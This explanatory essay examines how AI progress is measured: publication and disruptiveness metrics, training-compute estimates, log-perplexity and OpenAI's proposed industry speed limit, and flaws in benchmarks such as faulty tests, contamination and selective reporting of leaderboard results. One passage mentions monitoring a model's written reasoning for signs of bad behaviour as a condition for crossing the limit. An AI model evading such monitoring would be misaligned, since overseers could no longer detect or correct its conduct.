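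The pattern is well documented, but the explanation is harder to establish because large fields differ from small ones in other ways, including age. A field can also keep the same central idea and still advance quickly, as AI has. The transformer is still the basis of leading language models nine years after its publication, which fits Chu and Evans's account. Yet in that time, language models have gone from translating sentences to working out the rules of unfamiliar games. Developers achieved much of this by making transformers larger and finding new ways to train and use them. Slow change among the most-cited papers is therefore poor evidence that capability is improving slowly. It might still matter if general AI needs an idea that researchers focused on transformers are overlooking.

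Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made a broader claim in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They measured disruptiveness by asking whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. To score a paper, they looked at later papers that cite it, the works in its reference list, or both:

disruptiveness = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *b* the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The score approaches 1 if a new theory makes everyone stop citing the old ones, and −1 if everyone cites it together with its predecessors. A paper with *a* = 6, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2 scores 0.4.

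Park and colleagues applied this measure to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field they studied. This happened because researchers published many more of the less disruptive papers, while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed about the same. Even if the finding is correct, it does not mean there are fewer breakthroughs than before.

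If a database has no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such records are more common among older papers and produce the reported decline. When they checked the original documents, most had references that the database had missed. They also found a similar decline after randomly rearranging the citations, as long as they kept the faulty records.

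Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant after removing these records, even in their critics' own analysis. That is a weaker result than the original, because with millions of papers even a small decline is statistically significant. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli separately argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that the score is distorted because reference lists have grown longer over the decades. The more works a paper cites, the more likely it is that a later paper will cite one of them too, which raises *b* or *c* and pushes the score toward zero or below even if the research is just as original.

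Some decline may well be real, but the famous figure of more than 90% is not reliable. It is also weak evidence about current AI, because the data covers science as a whole and stops in 2010, before neural networks became the dominant approach in AI.

### What companies do not publish

Companies build most of the most capable AI systems but write a small share of the literature. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* notes that companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. In 2024, they wrote 11.5% of the AI papers whose authors' affiliations are known, while universities wrote 68%. Publication counts therefore mostly reflect the work of people who do not build frontier models.

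Companies also appear to be contributing fewer of the most influential papers. In the AI Index's list of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That overstates the change, because Google alone has seven papers on the 2024 list and Microsoft has five, so the six evidently exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. The 2024 ranking will also change as citations accumulate. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that companies are publishing less of their important work on their own, which fits the common view that they now keep their best methods secret.

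Secrecy can make publication counts move in the opposite direction from capability. If a company discovers a better training method and doesn't publish it, capability rises, but the count is one paper lower than it would have been. University researchers may then write dozens of papers trying to work out what the company did.

### Papers that language models helped to write

Even before language models, researchers could benefit from dividing one result among several papers, because universities and funders reward long publication lists. Language models have now made each paper easier to write.

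Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated the effect of language models on researchers' output from 2.1 million papers posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT to learn which words it tends to use. They then found each author's first paper with the same pattern, and compared the author's later output with that of similar researchers who showed no sign of using a model. Authors who adopted language models posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

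The study cannot show that the models caused the increase. People who are about to publish a lot have more reason to try a writing tool, and each additional paper gives the detector another chance to find signs of one. The researchers also excluded the core AI fields to keep the AI boom from distorting their results. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to AI papers, although AI researchers are unlikely to be late adopters of language models.

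A moderate increase in how much some authors write could account for the recent growth in AI papers. If a quarter of authors wrote 36% more papers and the rest wrote as many as before, the total would rise by 9%, which is more than the 6.3% growth in 2024. Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from authors writing more, but the possible effect is large enough that analysts should not treat recent growth as evidence of more research.

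Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing is no longer a sign of good work. More complex language went with a higher chance of getting through peer review among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. The same pattern held for reviewers' scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, so this result does cover AI research.

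More recent evidence suggests that few papers are written entirely by AI. *MELD* (2026) describes a detector that flags text unusually similar to AI writing. At the threshold used, it flagged only 1% of comparable texts from 2016 to 2022. It flagged 4.1% of the arXiv text it examined from 2023 and 25.4% from the first seven months of 2026. It classified most of this text as polished or paraphrased by AI and less than 2% as generated from scratch. The true share generated from scratch could be higher, because a detector may misclassify a heavily edited AI draft as human writing. Still, most of these papers probably contain research that people did.

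arXiv's computer science section has already had to limit what it accepts. Its listing for October 2025, *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), has 15,237 entries. In late 2025, according to a notice signed dw64, the section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before their authors can post them. The notice gave an unmanageable influx of such papers as the reason. The rule makes arXiv more useful to readers but complicates counting. If the number of computer science papers dips in 2026, researchers may be doing just as much work as before.

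### What publication counts are good for

Counts help answer questions about the research community itself, such as where people are moving and what they are working on. Errors in a filter matter less when an analyst compares topics within one database over several years. The 2024 AI Index shows that machine-learning papers increased almost sevenfold between 2015 and 2022, while AI journal and conference papers each increased about two and a half times. Changing vocabulary may explain some of the difference, but the difference is too large to leave the direction in doubt. Researchers were switching from other methods to machine learning, or at least new researchers were choosing it.

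Counts also give some indication of national effort. AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026) says that China now leads in AI publications, citations and patents, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. China's share of the 100 most-cited papers also rose, from 34 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. An observer who took China's growing output seriously would have been less surprised by its models. Exact national shares are less reliable, because the AI Index could not identify the country of 39% of AI papers in 2024. A small change in one country's share may only reflect which universities the database recognised.

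Publication counts would be most valuable if they gave early warning of an advance, but their record at this is modest. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020), Klavans, Boyack and Murdick sorted papers into small research communities and forecast which would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Their forecasts met the accuracy target of a US intelligence research programme in six of nine major fields of science. This was a success, but the method predicts which topics researchers will move into, not what their systems will be able to do. Researchers often move into a topic after an advance has occurred. For example, most of the growth in machine-learning papers came after a neural network called AlexNet won an important image-recognition contest in 2012.

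Citation analysis has a similar weakness. The transformer paper had no citations when it appeared, and its title and subject gave little reason to connect it with general AI. CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* concludes that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions but can help an organisation keep up with new technologies or stay slightly ahead of them. It recommends combining data with human judgement. An expert who notices an unusual cluster of papers can read them and ask whether the method works.

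Keeping up with the field requires recent data, but the main publication counts come out slowly. The 2026 AI Index counts papers only through 2024. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped in only six months, so an observer who waited for the publication counts would learn about the research long after learning what the systems could do.

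## What do computing power and prediction error show?

Publication counts come out late and miss what companies keep secret. Computing power is harder to hide, because training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips running for weeks. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft used 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days on the first stage of training its MAI-Base-2 model. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the effort behind the model before Microsoft finished it.

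Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. They track it because models with more training compute tend to perform better, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers have spent more and partly because hardware has improved. At that rate, it grows more than 1,600-fold in five years.

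### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer does not publish the figure, Epoch AI's *Estimation* prefers to count the operations that the model's design and data require. For most language models, a simple formula comes close:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

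Microsoft AI (2026) says that it trained an earlier model on 30 trillion tokens, and Lockwood, in *MAI-1*, says the model has 35 billion active parameters. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model has a trillion parameters in total but uses only a small part of them for each token. Using the total in the formula would give an answer almost 29 times too high.

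The other main method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. OpenAI trained ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for about 2,500 chip-days on processors with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and got 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, but Lockwood estimates about 20% for Microsoft's earlier model. An estimate that assumed 40% for that model would be about twice the true number of operations.

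Epoch gives each estimate a 90% confidence margin of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the least certain group. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. With a factor of 31 in each direction, the top of the range is about 960 times the bottom. Errors this large hardly affect a trend over a decade, in which compute grows more than a millionfold, but they can easily reverse the ranking of two current models.

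If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. Using such estimates to show that compute improves scores would be circular, so Epoch tells analysts to leave them out of studies of that relationship.

These figures normally cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A developer may also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the computing power used to train the larger one.

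### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers also find ways to get more out of the same hardware. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes gains from better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute, the amount of computation the old method would have needed to do as well:

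effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year if efficiency triples annually, or 30-fold if efficiency grows sixfold. After three years, effective compute is 3,375 times its starting level at the lower efficiency rate and 27,000 times at the higher one, an eightfold difference that comes only from the disagreement about efficiency.

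Efficiency is easiest to measure inside one company. jianyuh (2026) describes how Microsoft does it. The company trains a series of increasingly large models with its usual method and fits a curve to their prediction error:

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *E*

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the compute and *E* is the floor, the error that would remain however much compute the company used. *A* and *α* come from fitting the curve. Suppose *E* is 0.5, *A* is 0.4, *α* is 0.1 and the smallest model's compute is 1. The smallest model has an error of 0.90, and a model with ten times the compute has an error of about 0.82. If a new method reaches 0.82 with twice the smallest model's compute, it is five times as efficient. Microsoft repeats the comparison at several sizes because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

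Comparisons between companies give much less consistent results. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that its training is 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Magic, another AI company, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* to be 127 times as efficient as the same DeepSeek model, but only 15 times as efficient as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Together, these claims would make Magic at least ten times as efficient as Microsoft, but the two companies probably measured different things. A model predicts text best when the text resembles its training data, so the choice of test data can make a method look more efficient than it is.

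The result also depends on which ability the analyst holds constant. Epoch estimates that training models to reason before answering lets developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute, but the reduction varies by benchmark. Other comparisons measure how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. These can overstate the improvement in methods if the later model learned from the earlier one's answers, because the later model's total excludes the compute used to produce them.

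### GPT-5 used less compute and performed better

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each new generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, the model before it. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, so ranking the two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order.

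This is because training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to use what it has learned, for example by practising on problems and being rewarded for correct solutions. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the developer can get the same result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

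OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a larger model, but Epoch argues that this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but the research and development behind it probably took more compute in total.

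*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, argues that more pretraining still helps, although many people took GPT-4.5 as evidence that it no longer did. It compares GPT-4.5 with eight Llama 3 models. Meta released these within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much, so they show how much performance normally improves with compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did as well as that trend predicts or better. In 2025, however, post-training gave more improvement for the money.

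GPT-5 was one of several exceptions. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

Epoch expected this gap to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and further growth would then substantially raise total training compute. Training compute is therefore a reasonable guide to long-term trends in what developers can build, but a poor way to rank models trained differently.

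### What log-perplexity measures

Prediction error has an advantage over effective compute because it doesn't require separate estimates of compute and efficiency. Better pretraining methods and more pretraining compute both reduce prediction error. In November 2026, when OpenAI proposed prediction error as a shared measure of progress, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a personal capacity.

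A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text begins "She put" and continues "the kettle on". The model gives "the" a probability of 0.8. After seeing "the", it gives "kettle" 0.25, and after "kettle" it gives "on" 0.5. The error, or loss, on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

| Actual next token | Probability | Loss |
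|---|---|---|
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| kettle | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average, about 0.77, is the model's log-perplexity on these three tokens, also called cross-entropy loss. If the model had been certain of every token and correct, it would be zero. Perplexity itself, as Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, explains, is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(loss)

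The perplexity here is about 2.15, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. In a real test, the model predicts text that its developer has kept out of the training data, so memorising that data does not help.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit development

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity scores to encourage other developers to do the same. He argues that benchmarks go out of date as models master them, while prediction error is likely to remain informative. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the data as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki links different scores to different abilities. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI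 uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | "Groundbreaking" results on open mathematical problems |
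| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is having a method to succeed the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Developers would then agree on further limits and conditions. He is particularly worried that AI could start making major discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027. PYMNTS notes that he did not propose a number for the first limit or a date.

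### Comparing scores from different companies

Pachocki concedes that companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models and found that differences in tokenization can change perplexity by up to 21.6%.

Measuring error per byte of text, rather than per token, solves this part of the problem. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token, while another company's tokens average five bytes and its model has a loss of 1.0 per token. Both models have a loss of 0.2 per byte, so they predict the text equally well, even though the second has a higher loss per token. Microsoft and Magic compare models in bits per byte. Dividing the loss per byte by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to this unit, which gives 0.29 for both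 models.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supports the proposal in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. PYMNTS nevertheless presents Microsoft as a critic, because he said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested a model he calls MAI-2 Base, apparently the MAI-Base-2 described above, on OpenAI's data. It scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is valid because the two companies use the same tokens, but most developers do not have access to OpenAI's code. Suleyman suggested using bits per byte and new shared test data for comparisons with other companies.

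Even OpenAI's own series of scores may not be fully consistent. The company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published scores do not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a product of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits having little test data.

The unknown floor makes progress harder to interpret. No model can predict some tokens with certainty, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so the error cannot reach zero. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.40, the model has removed 10% of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.64, it has removed 25%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. Those reductions will also be the hardest to distinguish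 from chance, especially with little test data.

### What a prediction score misses

According to thezvi, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, the models learned to reason at length and improved greatly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar prediction scores, although OpenAI released them more than a year apart. Someone who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed most of the progress in this period.

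Pachocki accepts that the measure misses gains after pretraining. This is a serious problem for a limit on development, because a company could stop at the agreed score and keep making its model more capable through post-training. It could also leave code out of pretraining and teach it later, since the stages are increasingly hard to separate. Once there is a limit, companies benefit from a worse score. Pachocki's plan to include other measurements is therefore essential, but he has not specified them.

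He also concedes that log-perplexity does not correspond to any particular task. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low score does not prove accuracy. For example, two models might predict a 100-token solution in which one token is the answer. The first gives the other 99 tokens a probability of 0.99 each, the correct answer 0.4, and a wrong answer 0.6. The second gives the 99 tokens 0.95 each and the correct answer 0.9. The first model has the lower average loss (0.019 versus 0.052), even though it gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

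### Does better prediction bring more general ability?

A model should need many different abilities to get better at predicting its training text, because the text covers so many subjects. It can predict the end of a proof more easily if it can follow the argument, and the next line of a program more easily if it can work out what the program is for. But we can't infer from this which abilities will improve or when, and a model can also lower its error by learning small habits of style.

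OpenAI's scores support a general connection between prediction error and ability, but not a precise one. They come from one company and one type of text, and Pachocki matched them to abilities after the fact. He acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi points out that prediction error and mathematical ability may have improved together only because so much about AI was improving at the same time. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68–0.70 is not a strong test because he does not name the new abilities, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it.

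The Llama 3 comparison is better evidence because the models came from one developer within a short period. Those with more pretraining compute did better on benchmarks. The comparison uses compute rather than prediction error, but more compute normally means lower error among models trained the same way. To test prediction error more directly, researchers could give the same post-training to several base models with different prediction errors and see whether those with lower error do better on a wide range of tasks.

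Microsoft's model allows a rougher check because it scores close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If Microsoft's finished model is much weaker than Sol, either post-training makes most of the difference or predicting OpenAI's code well is a poor measure of a model's other abilities.

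## What does a benchmark score measure?

Prediction error doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. A benchmark tests the finished model on tasks that people recognise as useful or difficult. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and are now the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models.

A model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, is the percentage of 500 tasks it solves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to change the code. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and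 the other checks that everything else still works. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test.

Concluding from a high score that a model is good at software engineering requires assuming that these tasks represent software engineering, that the tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones, that the model had not already seen the fixes, and that the harness gave it a fair chance. Calling the score "human level" also requires assuming that people did the same tasks under comparable conditions.

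### Do the tasks represent the ability?

Bugs are convenient for a benchmark because open-source projects publish the reports, the fixes and the tests. But programmers also decide what to build, design large systems and find out what customers want, and a score for fixing bugs doesn't directly measure that work.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences for such weaknesses. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their tasks from datasets that were easy to get. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were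 contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks offered any evidence that they measured what they claimed to.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The review showed that many builders had not justified their tests, but it did not show that the tests fail.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how benchmarks rank models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and a benchmark of something else should rank them less similarly. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that were saturated or sensitive to formatting. Rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test were about as similar as rankings from two tests of the same kind. Among tests of reasoning,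 comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Some benchmarks may measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

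The overlap between reasoning and knowledge may arise because the tests fail to separate the two abilities, or because models that are better at one really are better at the other. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, high scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test are not two independent signs of breadth, which weakens a common argument that a model is close to general AI.

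### Are the answers right?

The first version of SWE-bench contained many faulty tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

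The most common fault was that tests required details missing from the problem description. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

The 138 tasks are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones make up about 16% of it. If nobody could pass those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which suggests the best model was about three points below the highest achievable score, rather than 19. OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed many tasks with the opposite fault, tests that accept a wrong fix.

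OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while a team of engineers judged 249 (34%) broken.

These figures show that faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. If 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task but no broken ones scores 66%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. But even if every broken task had gone from failed to passed, 23 of the 57 points gained would still have come from sound tasks.

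Mathematics problems have clearer answers than programming problems, but mathematics benchmarks contain errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Florian Brand, who builds evaluations, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that undergraduates used to write the questions, then doctoral students, and now leading experts do, but even the experts are sometimes slightly wrong.

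### What has the model already seen?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes anyone can copy.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and these added about six points to its score. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this setting around version 4.1.

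OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points it added to their scores.

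Contamination distorts scores most when the tests are also faulty. If a test requires a detail that the task description omits, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, while a better programmer who hasn't seen it fails. The score on such tasks depends more on memory than on skill. Given OpenAI's estimate of the faults, a score far above 84% on SWE-bench Verified would be more a reason to suspect contamination than a sign of excellent programming.

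One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on similar new questions, probably because they had been trained on the old ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, includes some private questions for this purpose. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, the exam's makers periodically compare models' results on the private and public questions.

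As with the ARC-AGI tests, a private set of questions cannot reveal whether a model was trained on similar ones, because such training raises scores on the private and public questions alike. Developers can also tailor a model to a test without training on it, by keeping whichever methods raise the score. The resulting ability may be real but narrow, and only a different kind of test can show how narrow it is.

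### Were the conditions fair?

Two testers can get different scores from the same model. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and the model averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because benchmark administrators often do not publish their instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the harness can matter even more when a model has to act over many steps.

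Answer formats can hide ability. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond, but three weaker models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch's tests. They often failed to give their answers in the required format, and the scoring program gave them no credit for those questions.

Chance also affects scores. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are like a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is:

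standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is 1.8 percentage points. With 43 tasks, as in the corrected top tier of FrontierMath, the standard error at the same success rate is 6.1 points, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be luck. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

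Only 32% compared models with people. Even when a human baseline exists, it may not be the comparison readers have in mind. For GPQA, experts tried one another's questions, and physicists found the chemistry questions very hard. A model that beats physicists at chemistry has more breadth than they do, but it may still know less chemistry than a chemist. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions in dozens of subjects to Humanity's Last Exam. No single person could be expected to do well on all of them, so a model could score below the specialists in every subject and still outscore any individual.

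The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came close to an ideal comparison between AI and humans. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that the contest's official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Readers also knew that the AI systems were being compared with exceptional teenagers.

### Which scores do companies publish?

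A company that tests many models and publishes only the best result can look better without improving any model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice at Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and choose which results to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

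Suppose the 27 versions were equally good, and chance typically moved each one's rating up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that tested only one equally good model would not get this advantage. The versions probably differed, so part of the top version's lead would be real, but the published rating alone isn't enough to tell how much. Testing the chosen version again on fresh votes would remove the advantage, provided the company had to publish the new result.

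### What does saturation show?

When FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

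The two scores come from different sets of problems, because the original had 50 and the corrected version has only 43. If errors were as common in this tier as in FrontierMath overall, and each made the official answer wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 58% on the original. The scoring program may also have rejected correct answers from the first models. The corrections probably account for some of the increase, and running a model from July 2025 on the corrected problems would show how much. Even so, a model that solves nearly all of the 43 is far better at such problems than one that solved two or three of the 50.

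Saturation can mean that models have acquired the ability being tested or that the test covered too little of it. The Winograd schema, a pronoun puzzle, is an old example. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recalled on the organisation's podcast that a high score on such puzzles once appeared on a list of signs that AGI was near. Models have since mastered the puzzles without AGI following. Burnham still considers this meaningful progress, because the puzzles required a command of language that computers had lacked. His colleague Tom Adamczewski replied that AI would have had little impact if it had stopped there.

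Several kinds of evidence can help separate the two explanations. If a model does as well on new problems of the same type, it has done more than memorize the old ones. Testing on new problems matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI had access to most of the benchmark's problems. If the model also improves in related areas where developers have less reason to train it, the ability is probably broad. Epoch uses chess puzzles this way, since a model that can reason through very hard mathematics should also be able to reason through chess. Burnham reports that models had made only halting progress on the puzzles.

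A tester can also make the same task harder and see where models start to fail. Epoch and METR built MirrorCode for this purpose. The model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation; it can run the original program but cannot see its code. The programs can range from ten lines of code to many millions. When Adamczewski described the early results, the best systems had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines but had not completed the hardest ones, at around 100,000. The test remains informative after models master the easier tasks, but it covers only software with an exact specification.

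Usefulness at work is further evidence of what a score measures, and AI has often been less useful than people expected from its scores. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy far more than it did.

### What can benchmarks still establish?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that they have worked anyway, and that rankings are the reason.

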